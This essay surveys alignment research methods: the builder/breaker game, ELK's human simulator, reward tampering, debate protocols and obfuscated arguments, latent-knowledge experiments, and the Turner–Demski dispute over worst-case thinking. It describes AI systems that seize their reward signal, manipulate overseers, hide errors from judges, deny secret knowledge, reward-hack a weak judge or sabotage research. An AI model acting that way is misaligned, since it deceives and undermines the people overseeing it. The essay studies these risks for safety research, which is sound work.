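An objection in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* applies to any plan that teaches an AI through feedback, whether or not the plan includes a reporter. Suppose developers reward an AI when they approve of what it does. The rewards are consistent with an AI that has learned what the developers want, but also with one that has built a detailed model of how people assign rewards and has made high rewards its goal.

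An AI that wants high rewards behaves like one that wants what its developers intend, as long as the developers judge correctly and the AI can't influence them. When it gets the chance, the AI that wants high rewards may take control of the reward signal or manipulate the people who provide it. More feedback of the same kind doesn't help, because an accurate model of the feedback process will fit the new feedback too. The human simulator in ELK is one example of this failure.

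Demski thinks any robust plan has to give convincing reasons why this won't happen. There is already evidence that it sometimes happens, but Demski would worry about more capable systems even without that evidence. A builder can still answer the objection with an argument about what training favours.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an AI receives feedback only about the situation it is in. It might adopt the hypothesis that its goal is to maximise whatever number the reward circuit produces. Nothing it experiences can contradict this hypothesis. If it tampers with the circuit and the number goes up, that is a success under the hypothesis.

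*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proposes also giving feedback about other situations. People could give a low score to a hypothetical case in which the AI has tampered with its reward, which would give the AI evidence against the hypothesis. Demski regards this as significant progress, but says a breaker could reply that the AI might instead try to manipulate the people elsewhere who are judging it. The builder has fixed one version of the failure but hasn't answered the general objection.

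### A recipe for counterexamples

Philosophers faced a similar series of repairs after Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that a justified true belief isn't always knowledge. The man who reads the right time from a stopped clock is a case of this kind. For decades philosophers proposed better definitions, and others found new counterexamples to them. Zagzebski (1994), in *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems*, explained why this kept happening and gave a procedure for producing the counterexamples:

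1. Start with a false belief that is justified strongly enough to count as knowledge if it were true. It is false only through bad luck.
2. Add a piece of good luck that makes the belief true, without changing the justification.

For example, Mary looks into her dimly lit living room and believes that her husband is there. Her eyesight is good, and she is nearly always right about this. Today the man she sees is her husband's brother, who she thinks is in Australia. Her belief is justified but false. If her husband is also in the room, on the other side where she can't see him, her belief is true and as well justified as before, but she doesn't know that he is there.

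The recipe works on any definition of knowledge that adds a condition to true belief, provided that the condition is closely connected with truth but doesn't guarantee it. Some philosophers tried to avoid this by adding the condition that no further evidence would undermine the belief. Zagzebski replied that if this covers all possible evidence, no false belief can satisfy it, because there is always some evidence against a falsehood. The condition then guarantees truth, which few philosophers were willing to require. If the condition is weaker, the recipe still works. A doctor might have excellent evidence that a patient has a certain virus, although the symptoms come from a different, unknown one. If the patient happens to have just caught the first virus too, the doctor's diagnosis is true but isn't knowledge.

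A breaker can use a similar procedure against training by feedback. If high scores usually accompany the behaviour the developers want but don't guarantee it, the breaker can look for a situation where unwanted behaviour would score higher, and describe a model that does whatever scores highest. More careful judges make such situations rarer but don't eliminate them.

A philosopher can refute a definition of knowledge with a single possible case, but the breaker in ELK also has to explain how training could produce the bad model. This is why so many of the arguments are about whether a human simulator would be simpler or faster than an honest reporter.

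Zagzebski saw three ways to escape the recipe. A philosopher can require justification to guarantee truth, accept that knowledge may involve a lot of luck, or add a condition about luck to the definition. A builder has similar choices. The builder could make the feedback so good that it leaves no gap, which nobody knows how to do, or settle for a model that is usually right. Or the plan could put a condition on how the model reaches its answers, as the Alignment Research Center hopes to do by looking inside the reporter.

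### From a recurring objection to an impossibility proof

If the same objection keeps defeating new plans, the breaker can try to prove that it defeats every plan of a certain kind. In *My research methodology*, Christiano hopes to combine his failure stories in this way when he runs out of new algorithms. A commenter on the post compared his approach with that of Nancy Lynch, a computer scientist who has proved many impossibility results about networks of computers.

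In the passage the commenter quoted, Lynch describes working on a solution until she gets stuck, then on a proof that none exists, then on a solution again. She advises against working only on the proof, because the task may turn out to be possible. Her first guesses about whether a problem could be solved have been wrong about half the time. Alternating also helps because the reason one algorithm fails may apply to all algorithms, and the point where a proof breaks down may suggest an algorithm that works.

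Lynch found that all the proofs in her field rest on the idea that a computer will behave the same way in two situations if it sees the same thing in both. The human simulator counterexamples use a similar idea. If footage of a real diamond looks the same as a false picture of one, people will give the same answer about both, so their answers can't teach a reporter the difference.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* turns this idea into a theorem about feedback. Suppose the true reward for each situation is a number r between 0 and 1, but the AI sees only a reading that may be corrupt. For any such world, there is a mirror world where the true reward is 1 − r and the corruption is different, so that the AI sees exactly the same readings. It therefore behaves in the same way in both worlds. If its average true reward is G in one of them, the average in the other is:

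1 − G

G and 1 − G can't both be above one half, so the AI does no better than one half in at least one of the worlds. For example, a robot might get a very high reward reading when it stands in the shower. That reading may be corrupt and the true reward for staying there low, but if the robot bakes cakes instead, the reading for cakes may be the corrupt one.

The theorem shows that a builder has to assume something about how the readings relate to the true reward. Because it allows any kind of corruption, it doesn't rule out learning from rewards in practice. Feedback about other situations helps only if some of it is reliable, so a builder who uses such feedback has to defend that assumption.

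One of Lynch's own results shows how much can depend on such an assumption. She and two colleagues studied a connection that can lose packets of data, where each packet carries a label from a limited set. They proved that no method could deliver messages reliably if it needed at most a fixed number of packets per message in the best case. This limit looked like a technicality, and they tried to prove the result without it. Meanwhile, other researchers found a method that worked by sending more and more packets for each later message. It was too slow to be practical, but it disproved the stronger claim.

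A proof can also be uninformative because the problem is badly stated. Lynch warns that if the requirements are too strong, a task may be impossible for trivial reasons, and if they are too weak, a trivial method may satisfy them. She also observes that engineers often keep working on a task after it has been proved impossible. This can be reasonable, since they may accept a system that works with high enough probability. A builder faced with a proof that no training strategy of some kind can guarantee an honest reporter could likewise give up the guarantee and try to make a dishonest reporter sufficiently unlikely.

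## Testing an objection by experiment

A builder who gives up on a guarantee and instead tries to make a failure unlikely needs to know how likely the failure is. Argument alone rarely gives a number, but an experiment sometimes can. In the comments on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski accepts that if the breaker uncovers a testable assumption, the builder's next move may be to test it.

Demski also admits to a bias against such tests, because it is hard to generalise confidently from today's models to far more capable ones. Turner, who argued for experiments, seemed to Demski to assume that people, present models and future systems are all broadly similar. If they aren't, we may learn little about future systems by testing present models.

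One commenter on John Wentworth's December 2024 postmortem of alignment research argued for much more testing. The commenter thinks the theoretical objections to ELK and debate are too weak to justify abandoning either, and that researchers sometimes stop at the first apparent obstacle. Theory can also be a poor guide to what works. For example, the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is NP-hard, but some restricted versions have fast solutions. The commenter thinks the field most lacks the skill of turning the moves of builder and breaker into experiments on the most capable language models.

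An experiment's usefulness depends partly on what the breaker claims. If the breaker claims only that training could produce a bad model, producing a hundred good models doesn't refute the claim. An experiment is more useful when the breaker claims that training usually produces a bad model, or that people can't spot a certain kind of false argument.

The experimenter also has to know the right answer when the overseer doesn't. Researchers usually arrange this by choosing a weak overseer. For example, people who know little physics might judge arguments about physics problems, or a small model might grade a larger model's mathematics, while the experimenter has the answer key.

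Daniel Filan argued in April 2021 that a bad experimental result is easier to interpret than a good one, while interviewing Beth Barnes, who had run experiments on debate at OpenAI. If people can cheat under some set of debate rules, a powerful AI surely could, but people's failure to cheat wouldn't show that the rules were safe. Barnes agreed that strong assurance was probably out of reach, and hoped for principled arguments that the rules exclude whole classes of dishonest strategies.

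### Debate and the first human experiments

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI agents by having them argue with each other in a zero-sum game. Two agents take turns making short statements about a question or proposed action, and a human judge decides which gave the most true, useful information.

Suppose two debaters are arguing about where someone should go on holiday. One suggests a destination, and the other objects that the traveller's passport won't be ready in time. The first replies that a faster passport service would still cost less than flying to the rival destination. The judge only has to settle this dispute, without checking the climate or the other fares. If the opponent was free to attack any part of the argument and chose its weakest point, the rest is probably sound. This reasoning fails if the opponent is bad at finding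 faults, so Barnes says that a single transcript shouldn't convince anyone. The verdicts are meant to be rewards that gradually train the debaters to give correct answers.

Irving and colleagues proved that, in theory, a judge with limited computing power could use debate to settle problems far too large to check directly. They assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power.

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, February 2020) describes a search for rules that would let evaluators get correct answers from experts without being experts themselves. People who knew a good deal of physics played the AI debaters, and the judges, recruited through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk, knew little physics. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) describes further tests. By then, the researchers had found several ways to cheat and had changed the rules to prevent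 them.

In a debate about melting icebergs, one debater used "the iceberg" to mean either the ice alone or the ice plus an air bubble inside it, depending on which suited the argument. The remedy was cross-examination, in which the system saves a copy of the debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy has no access to the rest of the debate, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning.

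Debaters could also steer the discussion away from their weak points. Under the new rules, a debater can choose which claim to examine next by giving up a small part of its score. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is earns those points back, but a dishonest one attacking a sound argument keeps losing points without finding a flaw.

Another problem was overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so while the dishonest debater says 99.99%. The dishonest debater will look better 98% of the time. The researchers therefore adopted a scoring rule that penalizes confident mistakes. With a logarithmic score, the overconfident debater gains about 0.02 points on the honest one when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, so the honest debater scores higher on average.

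### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano found one problem they couldn't fix by changing the rules. A dishonest debater can often make a long argument containing a fatal error that neither side can find. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false, but can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

The simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a huge number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. The dishonest debater says that it has no prime factors, because there are none below some number X and none above it. A standard test shows that factors exist, so at least one of these claims is false. But the opponent can't reliably tell which claim to attack, because that ability could be used to find the factors, which would take more computing power than anyone has.

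Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble, because a judge could see that the proof behind the test is much easier to check than the search for factors. They are more worried about ordinary arguments about physics. In these, the dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The debater argues that the sub-claim is true and supports the answer, then defends the sub-claim in the same way, and so on. If the answer is wrong, some of these claims will be false, but the debater can make the argument without knowing which.

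The judge can't reject an argument just for being long, because honest arguments are long too. The researchers wrote out less than half of two honest physics arguments, and each already had around 30 claims. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident in an individual claim to favour the honest side. If each claim is 99% likely to be true, 30 independent claims would all be true only about 74% of the time. Spot checks don't help much either. If one step in a thousand is false, checking ten at random finds it 1% of the time.

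The researchers concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for flaws, or robust enough to stay correct unless it contains many flaws. They thought many important decisions lacked such an argument.

Irving and others had raised the general problem years earlier, on theoretical grounds. In the experiments, people then found they could construct such arguments in ordinary language. This was fairly weak evidence, and Barnes told Filan that they hadn't robustly shown by experiment that the strategy works. They had written some examples, looked them over and judged that a debater could get good at producing more. Barnes was pessimistic about debate as a result, but didn't think others had to agree.

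### Protocols that avoid the problem

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) dropped the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. In its protocols, the honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem would take, and wins even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the reasoning is. For example, a person might check only a few sentences of an AI-written contract.

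The protocols require debaters to write out reasoning that people could verify in full, given enough time. This removes the advantage of a debate that expands only the disputed parts of an argument. It also excludes a lot of expert knowledge. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justifiably confident in an answer without being able to write down an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

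*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returned to expanding only part of the argument, but gave the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, divides a claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each one and doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice then has to pick a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low.

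Suppose Alice presents ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither player knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If Alice does the same at the next level, the error is about 0.01. Alice's reward depends on the size of Bob's error, so she gains very little by hiding the flaw from everyone.

The drawback is that Bob can defeat a correct argument by expressing small doubts about many of its sub-claims. The protocol therefore works only for arguments that are stable. If ε is the largest chance that the answer to any single sub-claim is wrong, stability means that:

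P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

Here ρ (rho) measures how sensitive the argument is to errors. Suppose we conclude that a drug works if most published studies support it, and two-thirds of them do. Then ρ is 4, so a 1% chance of error in each study can overturn the conclusion at most 4% of the time. If a conclusion needs all of 99 claims to be true, ρ is 99, and a 1% chance of error in each claim could overturn it up to 99% of the time.

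The protocol rejects a true answer if the only arguments for it are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, because the protocol can't tell true unstable arguments from false ones. The amount of computation Bob needs also rises steeply with the number of sub-claims at each level. One factor in that amount is 64 for two sub-claims and about a billion for ten.

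In May 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute based *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* on this protocol, which was still unpublished. The sketch concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. A developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
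2. Debaters who play this well give wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the agent is in use.
4. The company can tolerate that many errors.

The first claim needs evidence that the agent isn't passing up highly rewarded strategies during training, and according to the sketch, nobody knows how to get that evidence. The second claim depends on the protocol ruling out obfuscated arguments and on human judges rewarding correct answers reliably enough.

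An early version of the prover-estimator paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the paper's authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version uses the definition given above. The sketch had named the stability requirement and the protocol it relied on, so a reader could tell which part of the safety case the error affected.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) simplified the protocol. Alice again divides a claim into sub-claims. Bob can either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or choose a sub-claim to examine next.

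Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support her claim, when in fact no more than half do. At least a quarter of the papers she cites must then be wrong or misdescribed, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of catching her by picking one at random. If she says that 50 out of 99 papers support it, a single bad one could overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50. The rules don't let her rely on an argument like that.

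If each claim splits into 99 sub-claims over three levels, the full argument has 970,299 end points. If ρ is 4 at every level, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim, and 300 debates catch it about 99% of the time. This guarantee holds for each question, whereas the 2025 protocol guaranteed only a good average across questions. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

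They also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions. Making debate handle fragile arguments requires assuming something more about human judgements, such as a pattern that connects the answers to different questions. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead develops proofs with a single prover and no opponent.

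The amount of human work may be a smaller obstacle. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that a judge needs to inspect very few bits of a debate transcript to reach the right answer, even for complex problems. But the 2020 objection still applies to fragile arguments, because inspecting fewer bits doesn't make them more stable. The theorems also don't establish how many important questions have stable arguments. If few do, debate will be safe but not very useful.

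### Debates with real models

In early experiments, debate helped judges when the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't see, but it helped much less consistently when everyone had the same information.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about little-known scientific and technical developments, and each spoke three times in at most 100 words. The debaters weren't given a hidden text. About half the judges began with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

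Individual judges chose the right statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. When a single AI argued for one of the statements and answered the judge's questions, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. AI judges didn't benefit consistently. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%.

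The improvement in human judges is encouraging, but 57.6% isn't much better than guessing between two statements. A safety case needs judges who are right nearly all the time. The experiment is also weak evidence about obfuscated arguments, because a debater can't build a very long argument in 300 words.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a model. One copy of a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash solved mathematics problems, and another criticised the solutions. A weaker model, which didn't change during training, judged whether each solution was correct and supplied the rewards. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

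Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer, and accuracy held up. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The researchers consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak, since developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

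In early runs with no word limit, the critic began writing much longer replies and soon won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was correct. The judge was biased towards long answers. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this, but may prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that players will probably learn to exploit the judge during debate training unless developers restrict them in some way.

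This experiment is somewhat encouraging for the builder, because debate did better than the obvious alternative under real training pressure. But the solver wasn't trying to produce arguments whose flaws no one could locate. Testing the 2020 objection would require problems with long arguments, debaters trained to hide errors in those arguments, and an answer key for the experimenter.

### Latent knowledge in language models

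Researchers have also tested whether they can recover correct information from a language model when its answers are false. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when Bob appeared. For example, the models labelled sums as correct or incorrect, and when Bob was in the prompt, they labelled a sum correct only if the first digit of its total was one too high.

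The researchers then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict the correct answers. They trained the probes only on prompts with Alice's name and tested them on prompts with Bob's. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the difference in performance between the truthful and untruthful settings. When the researchers trained it on easy questions and tested it on hard ones, it still recovered 75%. The models' activations therefore still contained information about the truth that probes could read, even when the models gave false answers.

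This result favors the builder, but Bob is a much easier case than the human simulator in ELK. Bob's mistakes follow simple rules that the experimenters chose, and a small amount of extra training added them to a model that could already represent the right answers. The breaker's worst cases involve a model whose concepts don't match human ones, and questions whose answers nobody can check.

Later experiments made the task harder. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact but deny knowing it. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective way to uncover the secret was to write the first words of the model's reply and let it continue, which didn't require looking inside the model. As with the quirky models, the experimenters had put the secret there and knew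 what they were looking for.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that uses no human labels. It searches for logically consistent answers that the model can easily predict from one another. On a task where human annotators scored 60%, the method scored 80%, the same as training on the correct answers. But it can find only concepts that are already salient in the model. When the experimenters secretly preferred poems that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than chance at identifying the poems they preferred.

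This limitation is a problem if the concept that stands out most is what people believe. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving a model one correct and one incorrect solution to a mathematics problem. Some prompts said that a character agreed with one of the solutions, which the experimenters had picked at random. The experimenters also asked about the factual accuracy of political statements, where the speaker's political leaning might stand out more than the truth.

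They tried methods that use no labels and methods that train on easy questions in the hope that the model would generalise to hard ones. None was reliable. On the political statements, most methods picked up political leaning even when the prompt was about accuracy. Combining methods helped only partly.

This experiment is the closest of these to the human-simulator objection, because it shows that a method meant to find the truth can find somebody's opinion instead. But it tests methods of extracting knowledge from an existing model, so it doesn't show that training a reporter would produce a human simulator. The models were also fairly small, with 8 billion parameters in the tests of competing features.

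A reporter should say what the model believes, which isn't always true. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) separates belief from truth using hard questions that a model consistently gets wrong, usually with the same false answer. The researchers trained the model to say whether its previous answer was true. Training on examples that matched the facts but contradicted the model's belief mostly failed to make it more honest in other situations. Much of the improvement returned when the examples instead matched its belief and contradicted the facts.

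This suggests that training can draw on a model's own beliefs about what is true. It also makes developers' work harder, because they can check facts more easily than a model's beliefs. If the model's beliefs are more accurate than those of the people labeling the data, their honest mistakes may train it to contradict what it believes.

Experiments like these can show how often particular methods fail, but they can't overturn the proof in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. That proof covers only training that depends on a model's behaviour, so it doesn't apply to probes, which read the model's activations.

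### Whether models learn about their graders

Demski objected to feedback in general because a model may come to pursue high rewards for their own sake. Turner doubted that a model trained first on imitation would represent its training process in detail early on, and so thought that rewarding it for approaching a diamond might teach it to care about diamonds.

The experiment by Kenton and colleagues shows that models can learn through training to exploit a grader's weaknesses without anyone pointing them out. The solver learned to give the kind of wrong answer the judge would accept, and the critic learned to write long replies because those won. These results support part of the objection. But reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that earns a reward, so a model could pick up both habits without representing the judge.

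Harris and colleagues tested whether a model can use a description of its evaluator. They rewarded a model for judging simple sums, but also for agreeing with a user's wrong answers. Each training prompt stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. After training, they told the model that the evaluator couldn't be swayed at all, a setting it had never seen.

The model then accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for models trained without the descriptions. When the descriptions didn't match the rewards, the figure was 47.6%, so the extra text wasn't enough by itself. Results varied between training runs, and only six of the nine produced a model that responded strongly to the description.

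In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model on politically slanted articles labeled with their slant, then asked it for unbiased ones. It was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% when the training articles had no labels. Before training on the slanted articles, the model scored 82.0%, so the labels prevented only part of the drop.

These results show that a model can learn how the rewarded answer depends on the grader, and can extend the pattern to a stricter grader than any it has seen. A human simulator would need a similar ability. However, the prompts described the grader, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would learn this without that description. The method also requires developers to know how their grader goes wrong, but in ELK they don't know which of their answers are mistaken.

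None of these experiments shows a model adopting high ratings as a goal. To look for that, researchers would have to examine a model's internals during training as well as its behavior. Turner suggested finding the concepts that influence a model's decisions before reinforcement learning begins, then tracking which ones the rewards strengthen. If a concept of the grader grew stronger than a concept of the task, the breaker would have much better evidence than a failure story.

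## When worst-case criticism narrows the search

Turner suggested tracking a model's concepts during training in a comment on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, as part of a broader criticism of the game. Turner argued that breakers keep raising speculative dangers, and that researchers keep treating them as real and giving up the plans that each danger would defeat. Eventually the researchers are working in a "tiny and contorted" part of the solution space and may have lost touch with the actual problem. Turner thinks hopes for worst-case robustness belong in that part.

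### Rewarding an agent for approaching diamonds

In Turner's example, developers train a network to predict data and imitate demonstrations. Then they reward it for approaching a diamond but not other objects. A breaker can object that the network might learn to pursue reward instead of diamonds.

Turner conjectures that the network won't yet represent its own training in any detail, although it may represent training in general. If it already has a concept of a diamond, the first rewards may connect that concept to its actions. The network would then score well by going to diamonds, which would leave little for later updates to correct. It might therefore never develop a part that pursues reward for its own sake.

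Turner admits that this argument may be wrong, but doesn't think that possibility justifies an extremely complicated scheme to stop the network from modelling its feedback. The simple setting may be the best place to solve the problem. In Turner's experience, breakers tend to conclude that basic reinforcement learning obviously won't work. Turner would instead ask which training conditions lead an AI to model its feedback process precisely.

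The right response also depends on how much time there is. Turner agrees that if developers had to choose a plan tomorrow, they should add up the probabilities of the dangers. But researchers who are deciding what to study, and could learn more, don't have to treat their present uncertainty as permanent.

Demski replied that the builder may contest a counterexample, and that Turner's argument about early rewards is a legitimate way to do so. Demski also compared the game to a heuristic search, in which each plan is a node that researchers can examine more closely, leave, and return to. Suppose a simple plan seems 30% likely to work and a complicated one 15%. A counterexample lowers the estimate for the simple plan to 10%, so the researchers turn to the complicated plan. If a closer look lowers the estimate for that plan to 5%, they should return to the simple one. Researchers who treated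 the counterexample as a refutation would keep repairing the complicated plan.

Demski thought Turner might be describing this mistake, but saw no reason the method itself would cause it, and suggested treating it as a flaw in Demski's own use of the method. Asked about having to choose a plan tomorrow, Demski answered that ideally nobody would build powerful AI at all, just as someone with no training who has one day to design a bridge should probably not deliver a design.

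Turner mostly agreed. Turner had conflated the ideal game with the game as people usually play it, and now narrowed the complaint to the usual practice, as Turner imperfectly remembered it. Turner also sketched a productive round. The breaker says the agent might seize control of its reward, and the builder explains why this seems unlikely. The breaker then asks what training algorithm the builder has in mind, and describes a specific way that algorithm could still produce an agent that seeks reward.

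Neither of them offered evidence about how often researchers drop plans too early, but the rules may be part of the reason when they do. Under the worst-case standard in the ELK report, the diamond plan fails if it could plausibly produce a reward-seeking agent, even if that outcome is unlikely. Demski's reply works better for the probabilistic version of the game, in which a plan can lose some credibility without being ruled out.

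### What Turner and Demski still dispute

Their main remaining disagreement is about what training favours. Demski points out that, before any training, a large enough network may by chance contain one small part that pursues reward and another that pursues diamonds. Both would earn the same reward, so something other than reward has to make training favour the one developers want.

Each training update moves a neural network in the direction that improves its score fastest, and Turner thinks this will mostly strengthen simple circuits that don't model the training process. Low-level features such as edge detectors form early and influence what the network learns next. The network may eventually understand its training and even deceive people, but Turner doesn't expect this to happen right away.

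Demski called this a crux. If researchers had a simplicity measure they could trust to exclude models of the training process, Demski would consider the problem of deceptive models basically solved. But the familiar measures don't seem to work. The shortest program that fits a lot of data from our universe may well contain a model of the universe, including the training process. Small circuits that perform complex tasks also have to model the world fairly deeply, because they are too small to store all the answers. According to Demski, people have tried without success to make Turner's argument work, though the direction isn't obviously wrong.

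Turner argues that the objection proves too much. A breaker could say of any training signal, even a perfect one, that some part of the network might model the signal and pursue it for its own sake. He also argues that the objection singles out one motive from the enormous range that early updates could strengthen. Another commenter accepted that the objection applies to every training signal and suggested that this may be why alignment is so hard, but Turner thinks the argument is simply bad. Demski expects that training will have to depend on the network's internals, so that it can treat two networks with the same outputs differently.

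They also disagree about an agent that ends up wanting both diamonds and reward. This doesn't worry Turner much, because an agent can value several things and will tend to choose plans that serve many of its values at once. Demski thinks it depends on how the agent combines them. Suppose it gives diamonds a weight of 51% and reward 49%. Option A is worth 2 for diamonds and 1 for reward, and option B is the reverse. An agent that maximises the weighted total compares

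A: 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 1 = 1.51

B: 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × 2 = 1.49

and always chooses A. With the weights swapped, it would always choose B and neglect diamonds. An agent that bargains between its values would choose each option half the time. Demski would prefer the second kind of agent but sees no reason to expect deep reinforcement learning to produce it.

### When every plan shares an assumption

A search can also narrow because everyone makes the same assumption. Turner (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, argues that this has happened to much of the field. Many plans begin with an objective that captures what people want (outer alignment), then try to produce an AI that cares only about that objective (inner alignment).

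The first part is so hard because a capable AI that cares only about its score will look for any plan that scores well, including terrible plans that the scoring method overrates. Turner is 95% confident that such plans exist for any objective of this kind. If someone who wants diamonds trains an AI to care about an expert's estimate of how many diamonds a plan will produce, that AI has a reason to fool the expert, which an AI that cared about the diamonds themselves would not have.

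Turner therefore rejects the assumption that the training signal has to express the final goal, because rewards can shape a network toward a goal without describing it. For example, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may start by giving it treats for lifting its front paws.

Turner gives two reasons to think that the usual framing is at fault:

- Researchers haven't found an objective that is safe to maximise for human values, but they haven't found one for making diamonds or copying a single strawberry either. If the complexity of human values were the main obstacle, the simple tasks should have been easier.
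- People don't acquire their values by becoming maximisers of their brains' reward signals. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade isn't trying to increase his reward. Turner guesses that this evidence is worth about one bit, which would take someone from 50% confidence that the framing is wrong to about 67%.

Evan Hubinger, who helped introduce the terms, has said that their biggest mistake is probably to presuppose that this is the right way to build an aligned model. Quintin Pope, whom the essay quotes, describes a class of problems in which a few wrong assumptions block almost all progress. People working on such a problem keep making their solutions more complex, when their assumptions may be ruling out a simple one. Years of failure are then little evidence of how hard the problem will be once someone finds the wrong assumptions.

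The "get what you train for" tactic that breakers use in ELK makes a similar assumption, that a model will do whatever scores best. This rules out any plan whose reward a model could exploit, including the plans Turner most wants to study, such as rewarding an AI when it makes you smile. A breaker would reject that plan because an AI could produce smiles in horrible ways. Turner replies that the plan is doomed only if no likely course of training would produce an AI that cares about people.

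That test is reasonable for deciding whether to keep studying a plan, but it would be reckless for deciding whether to use it. Turner accepts that not knowing how a plan would fail doesn't make it safe, and isn't proposing to train a powerful AI this way. Much of the dispute with worst-case researchers goes away if a counterexample can rule out using a plan without ending research on it.

One reader who reviewed the essay agreed that rewards work like a chisel but drew the opposite conclusion, that developers have even less control over the result and alignment is harder than it seemed. This is a serious problem for Turner's approach, because a builder who no longer needs a perfect objective must instead predict which values a long series of rewards will produce, and Turner agrees that nobody knows how to do this yet.

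### Why assume an eavesdropper

The opposite view is that solutions to the worst case are general. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* gives the example of cryptographers who wanted two people to be able to communicate privately even if an eavesdropper reads every message they send. Usually nobody is listening, but the assumption is still useful because a method that works against an eavesdropper also works without one. If the cryptographers can't find such a method, they learn that people need some other way to keep eavesdroppers out.

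A pessimistic assumption can also make a problem simpler. Cryptographers who assume the worst don't have to estimate how many eavesdroppers there are or which messages interest them. Similarly, researchers designing one kind of adversarial training assume they have no tools for looking inside a model. They expect to have some, but want a method that doesn't depend on them.

Suppose a breaker raises five dangers, each with an independent 30% chance of being real, and any one of them would ruin the simple plan. That plan will fail with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The chance that all five dangers are real is only 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%, but a builder who prepares for all of them is also covered in the more likely cases, because a plan that survives all five works whichever of them are real, including the 17% of cases in which none is.

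This favours the worst-case researcher as long as such a plan exists, somebody can find it, and developers can afford it. The argument also treats the 30% chances as fixed. If a few months of experiments could show that four of the dangers aren't real, designing around all five from the start would waste a lot of effort and might rule out the plan that would have worked. The long record of worst-case research in computer science shows that it can be both useful and misleading.

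### The simplex method

A factory owner choosing the most profitable mix of products, given limited labour and materials, has a linear programming problem. The possible mixes form a many-sided shape with one dimension for each product, and if there is a best mix, at least one lies at a corner. The simplex method, which George Dantzig introduced in 1947, moves from corner to corner, improving the result, until no neighbouring corner is better.

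In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems on which the simplex method takes exponentially many steps. Their shape is a slightly distorted cube, which has 2ᵈ corners for d variables, or about a quadrillion for 50 variables. In practice, though, the number of steps grows only roughly in proportion to the size of the problem, as Bach and Huiberts (2025) report in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*.

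Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, calls this perhaps the most famous failure of worst-case analysis. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that another algorithm, the ellipsoid method, never takes exponential time on these problems. By the worst-case standard it is the better method, but in practice it is too slow to compete with simplex. Anyone who rejected simplex because of the Klee–Minty examples would have given up the best tool available.

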